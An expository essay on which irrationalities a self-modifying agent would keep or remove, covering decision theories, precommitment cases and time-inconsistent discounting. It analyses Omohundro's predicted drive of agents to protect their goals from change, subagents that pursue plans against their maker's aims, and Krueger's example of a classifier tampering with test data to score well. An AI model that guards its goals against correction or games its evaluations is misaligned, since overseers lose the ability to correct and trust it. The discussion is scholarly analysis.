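# Which Irrationalities a Self-Modifying Agent Would Remove and Which Would Persist

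## Background: how an agent judges a change to itself

A self-modifying agent can change its own decision rule, beliefs, goals or policy. Researchers in decision theory (the study of rational choice) and agent foundations (the study of idealised reasoners that are part of the world they reason about) ask which changes such an agent would choose to make. This is hardest to work out when the agent is irrational in some way, because the irrationality can affect the agent's decision about whether to remove it.

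Suppose a program runs an archive, and its only goal is for as many books as possible to still exist in a hundred years. It expects to save 1,000. An engineer offers it two patches. One speeds up its search for decaying volumes, which would raise the expected number to 1,200. The other replaces its goal with burning books. The program judges both patches by its current goal, and it installs only the faster search because it expects almost no books to survive the other patch. With the book-burning patch, it would get much of what it then wanted and would presumably be glad of the change, but that later approval gives it no reason to install the patch now. The book-burning goal comes from Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which a malicious arsonist suggests it to a book-loving agent.

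### Rewrites, replacements and subagents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators can in principle modify itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) includes among the editable parts the layer that decides which edits to accept. So an agent can change its test for accepting edits, but it has to use the old test to decide whether to adopt the new one.

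The successor is whichever agent acts after the change. An agent that wants a different successor can edit itself, or it can build a new agent, hand over its resources and switch itself off. For predicting what it will choose, these come to the same thing. Either way the present agent picks from a range of possible successors according to what each would do with the archive, and no book's fate depends on whether the successor runs on the old machine or on the one next door. A commenter who writes as dxu treats the two as one choice in the discussion under Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), an essay that comes up again below. (The equivalence fails for an agent whose goals mention itself, for instance one that wants this very program to go on running.)

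A subagent is a separate agent that the first one builds or launches to act for it. The maker continues to exist, so two agents now act at once, and they may disagree. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents inside their own environment, describes an agent that wants to save the world and launches a subagent that wants only to make money. The subagent may come up with plans that destroy the world to make more money. The maker also keeps any flaw it had, which can lead it to interfere with the subagent later. However, an agent that cannot or will not edit itself can still build subagents. Omohundro imagines designers who give a system a revulsion against altering its own code, and expects that it might build proxy agents to run the altered computations instead.

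A property is reflectively stable if an agent that can modify itself keeps it. The archive program's love of books is reflectively stable, at least against the available patches, but its slow search is not. An irrational feature is one that departs from some standard of rational choice or belief. Decision theorists disagree about these standards, so the term means little unless the standard is specified.

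### The rule of present standards

Every case turns on one rule. The present agent judges a proposed change with its present goals, its present beliefs and its present decision rule. Write U for the value that it puts on each outcome, P for its probabilities, and s for a candidate successor. The value of handing over to s is

V(s) = Σ P(outcome, if s takes over) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that the agent considers possible. The agent makes the change if V(s), less the cost of the change, exceeds the value of staying as it is. The successor may have goals and beliefs of its own, but these enter the sum only through what they would lead it to do. The decision rule hides in the words "if s takes over", because decision theories differ over which consequences to credit to a choice.

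In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) requires a strict gain before an agent rewrites itself. This is reasonable, because an agent has no reason to make a change that improves nothing. The agent will therefore keep any flaw that it judges harmless to itself, even if the flaw looks silly to an outside observer.

The rule describes an agent that can predict the effects of a rewrite well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent anticipates a rewrite's effects and evaluates the future by its current utility function. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses computability theory to derive limits on how far any agent can verify a rewrite in advance.

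Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used this way of thinking to predict the behaviour of almost any sufficiently advanced AI system. He called the predicted tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that a self-modification affects every later step the agent takes, so the agent has strong reason to look for better algorithms. It has equally strong reason to work out what its goal is, represent it explicitly and protect it, because an error in the goal would make every later step worse, judged by its current goal.

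According to the expected utility theorem, an agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. An agent is irrational where it fails to do this. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Business rivals and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. An agent that can inspect its own code can also look for the others, and Omohundro expects it to want to eliminate all its irrationalities, provided that doing so does not use too many resources.

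The rule of present standards implies almost directly that an agent will keep its goals, but it does not imply that the agent will remove every irrationality. To do that, the flawed agent would have to calculate that each flaw causes a loss, and some flaws distort the calculation. If the archive program is certain that fire cannot damage vellum, it will judge that a patch correcting this belief introduces a mistake. This gap in the argument is the main reason for examining irrational agents one at a time.

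An agent may also have reason to change its goals in exceptional cases. Omohundro lists three: the utility function refers to the stored copy of itself, the function is so large that deleting unused parts would save enough space to be worthwhile, or the agent is in a conflict where it would gain by acquiring a taste for costly retaliation.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time the failure occurs, it no longer has the goal. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this desire unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic places her mistake at the moment she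 decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and chooses something that prevents one.

Another participant in the discussion put the disagreement into symbols, which is probably the clearest way to see it. Let V_t be the agent's values at time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises E[Σ V_0(s_t)] scores every future moment by its present values, so it protects them. An agent that maximises E[Σ V_t(s_t)] scores each moment by whatever values it will have then, so its best move is to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. The rule of present standards describes the first agent. Southan and his co-authors may well be right that instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to be of this kind. They claim only that dropping its goals would not be instrumentally irrational, not that an agent will in fact do so. Gallow,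 in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with random desires has some bias towards preserving them.

### Where an irrationality can sit

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, divides a rational agent into preferences over possible futures, beliefs about the world, and a rule for choosing actions based on both. The decision rule may be faulty, so that the agent chooses actions that serve its goals badly even when all its beliefs are true. A belief may also be faulty, as with the certainty about vellum, which no evidence can change.

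Standard decision theory evaluates whether an agent's preferences fit together, which the circular traveller's do not, and whether its acts serve them, but not what the preferences are about. If the archive program hates blue bindings so much that it would give up ten other books to be rid of one blue one, its preference is odd but, on the usual view, not irrational. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) extends this idea to machines with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers disagree with the usual view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, desire-based theories imply that a madman ought to intend the means to his mad end, while value-based theories presumably imply that he ought not.

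A self-modifying agent judges every proposed change by its present preferences, so a dislike of blue bindings never looks like a defect to the agent that has it. The agent will drop the dislike only if doing so serves its present preferences, including the dislike itself.

### Rival decision rules and Newcomb's problem

Disagreement about standards is sharpest over decision rules, and the usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. After the contents are fixed, the agent chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

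An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If q is its probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so it takes both whatever q is. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it expects $990,000 if it takes one box and $11,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. An agent that follows functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure, or a whole policy, and counts the effects of that output wherever someone copies or predicts the procedure. It also takes one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure.

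EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in other cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that stands to lose $150 million if a company scandal breaks. An honest and perfect predictor learns whether there is a scandal, and writes to ask for $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying would show that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one.

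In a Newcomblike problem, something outside the agent depends on a prediction or copy of its decision procedure. CDT agents get less than they could have in many of these problems. Whether that makes them irrational is contested, and Soares and Fallenstein, who find CDT unsatisfactory, acknowledge that many decision theorists side with it. A CDT agent's neglect of non-causal links is therefore irrational by the standard of FDT or UDT, but not by the standard of CDT. FDT and UDT are also incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of the "logical counterfactuals" that such theories need. The claim in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that FDT avoids all known weaknesses of CDT and EDT therefore seems generous.

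### Does rationality converge?

Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, uses "convergent rationality" for the idea that intelligent systems tend to become more rational as they grow more capable, by which he roughly means that they choose acts for their consequences. His example is a program that learns to classify inputs and is scored on its accuracy on test data. Some inputs are ambiguous, so better predictions alone will not bring it to 100%, but it could get there by tampering with the test data until only one class remained. Under a strong version of the thesis, a program with enough capacity and enough pressure to score well would start doing this. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not seem to, even when they have the opportunity. This is weak evidence, because he was reporting his own impressions and unpublished work.

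Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong. He thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes seek to become more rational, but there may be limits that self-improvement does not cross. He compares these with the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one never reaches ω, the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. Adding one gives ω + 1 only if they start from ω. Similarly, an agent might need to have a certain kind of rationality already to see any reason to adopt it. Soares and Fallenstein had reached a similar conclusion about decision rules: an agent has an incentive to get better at hitting its current target, which includes its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, but it would not by default change the target.

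The comparison is only suggestive. Krueger doubts that rationality has a single dimension, and an agent might easily cross one limit but not another. He also notes that random mutation and something like natural selection could take AI systems past limits that deliberate self-improvement never crosses. dxu thinks that agents tend to correct their irrationalities, but concedes that the evidence comes from toy agents that are rational in all respects but one. Humans may not follow the pattern, since their behaviour fits the framework of rational choice much less neatly. The same reservation applies to most worked examples in this literature, which are easy to analyse because their agents are irrational in only one respect.

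Another commenter on Krueger's essay expected that agents would modify some kinds of irrationality away, or leave them behind by building subagents, and that other kinds would stay. Sorting them requires asking up to three questions about each feature. The first is whether the agent, by its own estimates, expects the benefits of removing the feature to outweigh the drawbacks. If it doesn't, it will leave the feature alone. If it does, the second question is what the successor would be like, since an agent that gives up a bad rule need not adopt the one its critics recommend, and may write its old standard into the new rule in an altered form. The third is whether a subagent would share the feature, since an agent that never changes its own code may still build a subagent without the flaw, or one that has the same flaw with a different starting date.

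## A causal decision theorist about to face its own copy

A CDT agent neglects non-causal links, which is irrational by the standard of FDT or UDT. This irrationality is a convenient one to start with because it may be the agent's only fault. The agent can know its situation, calculate correctly and keep the same goals throughout. Soares and Fallenstein imagine giving such an agent two chances to change its decision rule, one before someone copies it and one after. It would take the first and turn down the second.

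### Two chances to rewrite

The agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move, and cares only about its own score. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both players are the same deterministic program, so they will make the same move, and the scores of 3 and 0 cannot occur. Both know that they are the same program.

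A CDT agent defects anyway. Its move has no causal effect on the copy's move, so it holds the copy's move fixed and assigns some probability p to the copy's cooperating. Its sums are then

- cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defect: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. The copy does the same sums, and each of them gets 1.

With self-modification added, the case has four steps. At t = 1 the agent may change its decision rule. At t = 2 someone copies the agent. At t = 3 each of the two agents may change its own rule, and at t = 4 they play.

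At t = 1 there is only one program, and the copy will have whatever code that program has when it is copied. Installing a rule to cooperate with the copy will therefore cause the copy to cooperate too. This is an ordinary causal effect, so the CDT agent counts it. It expects 2 if it installs the rule and 1 if it stays as it is, so it rewrites itself.

Suppose instead that the agent missed this chance and is still a CDT agent at t = 3. Installing the same rule now changes only one of two separate programs. If p is the probability that the other program ends up cooperating, the rewrite is worth 2p and staying the same is worth 2p + 1. The agent declines, the copy declines for the same reason, and each gets 1. But the two must still make the same choice, so if one had installed the rule, the other would have too, and each would have scored 2.

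The agent's refusal at t = 3 would be correct if a programmer could edit one of the two agents after the copying and leave the other alone, because the edited agent would then do best to defect. A CDT agent at t = 3 evaluates its own rewrite as if it were making that one-sided edit.

Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate even with an imperfect copy, such as an opponent that matches one's move 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is worth more whenever the match rate is above 75%. They also suggest a more natural setting, in which an artificial agent is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know it well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy.

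### What the agent turns itself into

The rule "cooperate with my copy" covers only one game. Soares and Fallenstein work out the more general change that an agent able to rewrite itself freely at time t would want to make. It would become an agent that, from then on, always does what would have been best according to causal reasoning from time t.

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. At time t the agent evaluates each policy as it would any proposed change, counting only the outcomes that installing the policy at t would cause, and it installs the one with the highest expected value. Its successor then follows that policy whatever it observes. An unmodified CDT agent recalculates at each moment, counting only the effects it can still cause, so its verdicts shift even though its preferences do not. The successor avoids this shift because it keeps following the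 calculation made at t.

Supporters of FDT call the successor Son-of-CDT. They group FDT with similar theories as "logical decision theories" (LDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, written from their point of view, describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am.

If the agent rewrites itself at 7am and the predictor scans its brain at 8am, the rewrite will affect the scan. A successor that takes only the opaque box will find $1,000,000, and one that takes both boxes will get $1,000, so the agent programs its successor to one-box in this case. If the predictor instead scanned the brain at 6am, nothing the agent does at 7am can affect the prediction, so it programs its successor to two-box, for the same reason that it would take both boxes itself.

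The predictor is equally well informed in both cases, because the 6am scan lets it foresee the rewrite and everything that follows. The agent treats the two cases differently only because its rewrite causes one prediction and not the other.

Son-of-CDT cooperates with a selfish clone created after 7am but defects against one created before 7am. The earlier clone also gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am, and it adopts the same decision rule. The two agents then defect against each other, even though both know they follow the same rule.

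Arbital describes Son-of-CDT, the successor that a CDT agent installs at 7am, as LDT about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about those formed before. An FDT or UDT agent has no such cut-off. Son-of-CDT follows a whole policy, as a UDT agent does, but the CDT agent chose that policy for the causal effects of installing it. The CDT agent had no reason to make its successor consider how the successor's output correlates with older copies and predictions, because all the benefit would come through non-causal links, which a CDT agent ignores.

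The clock time is shorthand for whether somebody else's behaviour depends causally on the rewrite. If a predictor made its forecast at noon from a 6am snapshot of the agent's code, Son-of-CDT would regard the forecast as beyond its influence. The same goes for the behaviour of a similar agent too far away for any signal from the rewrite to reach.

Arbital's summary also assumes that other agents respond only to behaviour, but one of its own examples contradicts this. A being named Upsilon fills the opaque box only for agents that decide by choosing the alphabetically first option. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon after 7am would have a good causal reason to become an alphabetical chooser. "Son-of-CDT" is a name for whatever the calculation at time t produces, and the result depends on what the agent expects to meet.

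The same cut-off applies if the agent builds a subagent instead of rewriting itself. A CDT agent that builds a subagent at 7am compares designs by their causal effects, as it would compare rewrites, and arrives at the same rule. If it builds another at 8am without having rewritten itself, the second subagent will ignore correlations from before 8am.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which an agent loses a lot because of a cut-off in the past, even though the agent mostly has to deal with the future.

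This case builds on a simpler one. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to threats. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases it. If the agent could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code, it would commit itself to refusing to pay, and the researcher would leave it alone.

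In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent knows this. After the researcher acquires the code but before the decision about the virus, the agent gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The researcher also knows about the patch, and so has to predict from the original code whether the agent will install it.

It would be better to be the kind of agent that installs the patch, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and would not release the virus. But let r be the probability that the researcher's analysis shows the original code refusing the patch, in which case the researcher releases the virus. The CDT agent treats r as fixed, since its own decision has no causal effect on that analysis. It expects to lose $150 million × r with the patch and $100 million × r without it. Installing the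 patch therefore appears to add $50 million × r to its expected loss, and the agent refuses the patch even if it is free.

The agent may even pay to avoid the patch. The amount depends on r, which Soares and Fallenstein note could consistently be 1. They calculate that the agent would then pay $49 million to keep the patch out. It would then also pay the ransom, for a total loss of $149 million. A UDT agent in the same position loses nothing, because it treats its decision about the patch as determining what the researcher will find in the code.

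Rewriting itself earlier would not have helped the CDT agent. At any time after its creation, its original code is a fact about the past, so it sees no benefit in a patch against people who might consult that code. It would turn down the patch even before the researcher had obtained anything. Son-of-CDT inherits this vulnerability and does not want to remove it. In practice, the flaw can do damage only while someone still has the original code, or something else that was correlated with the agent before its rewrite. Even if all of these disappear, the agent will not have corrected the flaw.

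It is less clear how far other agents could exploit this. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. According to Arbital, an LDT agent should get $9 from a CDT agent in either role if each knows the other's code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Soares, has argued that an LDT agent could hold out in the same way against any successor the CDT agent builds, because the CDT agent would not see its choice of successor as affecting the LDT agent's policy. This works only if the LDT agent knows where the successor came from, which the successor has an incentive to hide. The LDT agent's demands also must not depend on the successor's code. If they do, the rewrite causally affects them, and the CDT agent will have taken that into account when designing the successor.

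### Evidential decision theory has a different cut-off

EDT agents pay in the scandal case from the previous section, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. They put the chance of a scandal at only 0.4%, which makes paying a very expensive habit:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the letter, loses $100m | Gets no letter, loses $150m | $100.2m |
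| Agent that would refuse | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150m | $0.6m |

Suppose an EDT agent can rewrite itself to refuse to pay before any letter could arrive. Choosing the rewrite gives it no evidence about whether there is a scandal, and it would much rather learn that it is an agent that refuses, so it accepts the rewrite. If it has already received the letter, it turns down the same rewrite and pays, because refusing now would imply a scandal and a loss of $150 million. As with the CDT agent and its copy, the agent's decision changes even though its preferences do not.

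Soares and Fallenstein say in one sentence that EDT is unstable under self-modification in a similar way and for similar reasons, but they neither prove this nor derive an EDT agent's successor. Meacham (2010) gives an earlier worked example in *Binding and Its Consequences*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that can already see the contents learns nothing about them from its own choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor expects this, and the agent usually gets $1,000. An agent that takes only the first box, whatever it sees, usually gets $1,000,000. So before it sees the boxes, an EDT agent ranks that rule above its own.

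The cut-off for a CDT agent seems to depend on what its rewrite can cause, while the cut-off for an EDT agent seems to depend on what it has already learned. An EDT agent at 7am would write one-boxing into itself even if the predictor had scanned it at 6am, because the rewrite would be evidence that the scan had predicted one-boxing. For the same reason, it would install the patch in Retro Blackmail, provided it did not yet know whether the researcher would release the virus. Meacham describes an EDT agent that is past its cut-off from the start. Because its first beliefs already settle what is in the boxes, it never expects one-boxing to make it rich and does not want to commit to it.

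### Rules that recommend themselves

Well before anyone described Son-of-CDT, philosophers were asking which decision rules would recommend themselves. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes, that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so a sufficiently general rule can be applied to it. The rule will recommend a conflicting rule for some series and be "self-recommending" for others.

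Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divided Newcomb's problem into two stages. Before the predictor has gathered the information for its prediction, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, so it should commit to one-boxing. After that, it should take both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein cite this paper for the claim that a CDT agent will pay for a chance to precommit. The two stages correspond to the two sides of the 7am line. Burgess thinks this division resolves the problem, while Soares and Fallenstein think it shows what is wrong with CDT.

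Meacham made Skyrms's idea more precise. He defines a strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. Relative to given beliefs and values, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change their values or fail to follow the rule, because they would have reason to restrict their own future choices under almost any rule. Even with these agents excluded, he finds that both CDT and EDT can fail to recommend themselves.

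His example for CDT involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The value of each piece to her is proportional to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so she does better to accept each offer, and she ends up at −9. By CDT's standard, stopping after 100 pieces is a far better strategy than following CDT. A CDT agent may therefore want a new decision rule even if it never expects to meet a copy or a predictor. However, Eve's problem begins only with the first offer, so changing her decision rule beforehand would solve it completely.

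Yudkowsky has remarked that decision theory has several fixed points, or reflectively stable rules. CDT is not stable for an agent that expects to meet predictors. A CDT agent with that expectation changes itself to follow Son-of-CDT, which is stable, and never reaches FDT. Yudkowsky compares this with goals, since an agent that improves itself need not end up with either the decision theory or the goals that its designers would have wanted.

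Each possible time of rewriting produces a different Son-of-CDT. An agent that rewrote itself at 7am cooperates with a clone made at 7:30, while one that rewrote itself at 8am defects against such a clone. Neither has any reason to switch to the other's rule. Krueger suspected this kind of barrier when he compared the limits of self-improvement to the ordinal numbers.

Supporters of LDT consider their theory another fixed point. Arbital states that LDT agents prefer to remain LDT agents and do not need to precommit. This is plausible in problems where only behaviour counts, but nobody can prove it in general until the theory has a complete formal statement. It would also be false in a world where somebody hunted down agents for using LDT, because an LDT agent there would have reason to switch to another decision theory.

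### Does wanting to be replaced make a rule wrong?

All sides can accept that a CDT agent would rewrite itself before meeting a predictor that will read its new code. They disagree about whether the rewrite corrects a mistake or makes the agent irrational for good reasons, as in Derek Parfit's cases of useful irrationality.

Arbital argues that a CDT agent that modifies itself is repairing a mistake. At 7am, an agent that expects the predictor to visit at 7:30 might pay $100 for an assistant to stand beside it at 8am and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance at 8am, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even though it would then believe that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Economists usually consider it irrational to pay to have a switch thrown and then pay to have it thrown back,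 and they say the same of people whose discounting of the future reverses their plans. Arbital says a theory like CDT needs two subjects, one about how to choose rationally and another about the complicated irrational rule that a rational agent would force on its future self, while LDT needs only the first.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, gave what has become the standard answer. He imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes and gets $1,000, and Irene, who takes one and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel can admit that she does, because it would have been better for her to be the type of person the predictor expects to refuse the extra money. But she envies the full box Irene had the chance to take. Given the boxes Rachel actually faced, leaving the $1,000 behind would only have made her poorer.

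Others have separated the commitment from the act in similar ways. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which somebody rewards you for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you drink it. You can have a reason to intend something without a reason to do it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, treats it as uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. He denies that you would then decide rationally to take one box, because you would have turned your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

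This answer defeats the simplest version of the argument. Adopting a new rule is an act with its own effects, and CDT may rank it highest without contradicting anything it implies about the choice between boxes. Arbital also concedes that stability is not enough to make a rule correct. "Always choose the first option in alphabetical order" is a simple rule, and an agent using it to choose a decision theory would keep it over CDT, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory". Arbital therefore also relies on the claims that LDT agents do not have to believe anything false and that they end up richer in a wider range of problems.

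Defenders of standard decision theory might also say that these cases only show how useful it is to bind oneself to a choice in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view of Eve and her apple in 2004. Meacham calls the general version the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem does not excuse doing badly in the original. Other rules avoid the disaster even for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do given its initial beliefs.

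Even if the Binding Principle were true, it would not fully protect CDT. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent with unlimited power to bind itself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because no commitment it makes can affect the prediction. Retro Blackmail has the same structure, with the original code in place of the early prediction, and there too the agent does badly however it rewrites itself. Meacham counts such results against CDT, to be weighed with other considerations, but does not claim that they refute it.

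### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Schwarz's critique *On Functional Decision Theory* is mainly about whether LDT agents really do better. He had refereed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, and he published his objections after the journal rejected it.

Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having done something that would mean ruin if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single $1 payment. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory implies that the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and no available choice will change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises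 that the other accepts.

He then questions how to measure success. Among people facing a blackmailer, CDT agents fare much better, since they lose $1 while FDT agents are ruined. FDT agents come out ahead only if one also counts how rarely they get into this position. That comparison answers the question of which rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it gets the most over its lifetime. Schwarz thinks this question is reasonable but different from asking what somebody should do in a given situation. He adds that even the engineer should not always pick FDT, since the environment might punish its users.

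In another of his cases, FDT agents seem to do worse without any such punishment. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, which makes him miserable. A CDT agent in his place would have no children and a much better life.

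One commenter on the critique replied that the situations in which FDT agents lose are impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with a good one. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors all along. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to test a theory by how its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove this test is better. dxu defended FDT by arguing that a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version that the blackmailer is considering, and that the person's decision whether to pay determines whether they are real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version.

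Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. Suppose that, in the game against the copy, each player values the sum of both scores. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 4 and defecting gives 3. If the other defects, the totals are 3 and 2. A CDT agent with these values therefore cooperates at t = 4. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never arises in a world like ours.

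This answers the engineer's question well, but an agent that has to modify itself still faces the cut-off. At t = 1, a selfish CDT agent would be willing to install a concern for its copy's score, because the copy would then have the same concern. At t = 3 it would refuse, because by its present selfish values the new concern is worth 2p and staying selfish is worth 2p + 1. It also would not give itself a taste for revenge in Retro Blackmail.

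Part of the disagreement is about which problems are fair tests. Arbital counts a problem as fair if the payoff depends only on how an agent is disposed to behave, whatever algorithm produces the behaviour. Schwarz replies with Newcomb's Revenge, which looks like Newcomb's problem except that the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Agents who would one-box in the original get $1,000, and agents who would two-box get $1,001,000. The payoff depends on the agent's disposition in both problems, so Schwarz sees no reason to call only one of them unfair.

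A commenter objected that people constantly reward each other for being trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz suspected that the resemblance depends on oversimplifying what people want, since real people also care about integrity and about each other.

The relative frequency of the two problems also matters to a CDT agent deciding how to rewrite itself. Suppose accurate predictors will read its code only after the rewrite. Committing to one-box gains it $999,000 if it meets Newcomb's problem but costs it $1,000,000 if it meets Newcomb's Revenge. It should commit only if it thinks Newcomb's problem is more than about 1.001 times as likely as Newcomb's Revenge.

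## An agent whose plans reverse as time passes

A CDT agent that is about to meet a predictor changes its verdict because it can cause less and less as time passes, although it wants the same things throughout. Other agents reverse their plans because their preferences between rewards depend on how far away the rewards are. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 that day to $110 the next.

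An agent with discount function w(n) values a reward of size x that arrives after n days at x × w(n) now. Exponential discounting uses w(n) = γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting uses w(n) = 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means less patience. With κ = 1, the first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the 101st day reduces the remaining value by only about 1%.

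An agent is time-inconsistent if its preference between two dated outcomes reverses merely because time has passed. This is irrational by the standard that the best plan should remain best if nothing unexpected happens.

### Which discounting keeps plans consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it. He separated two reasons for how much weight someone gives a future pleasure. A person might care especially about drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, or he might care less about it because it is still months away. As time passes, the delay shrinks but the date of the birthday stays the same.

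Strotz proved that if the discount depends on how far away a date is, people keep to their plans only if they discount exponentially, at a constant rate. Suppose somebody decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 they face the same decision again, and they will confirm the plan only if the two years still have the same relative weight. Let w(n) be the weight of spending n years away, relative to spending now. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is w(2)/w(1) as seen from 1956, and w(1)/w(0) as seen from 1957. If this ratio is the same for every pair of consecutive years, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, so w(n) = γⁿ.

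Lattimore and Hutter allow the discount function itself to change as the agent ages. Write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k × w_0(t) for every day t from k onwards.

If the passage of time multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, the agent's rankings stay the same and it never reverses. If the relative weights of two dates change, the agent will rank some pair of rewards on those dates one way on day 0 and the other way later.

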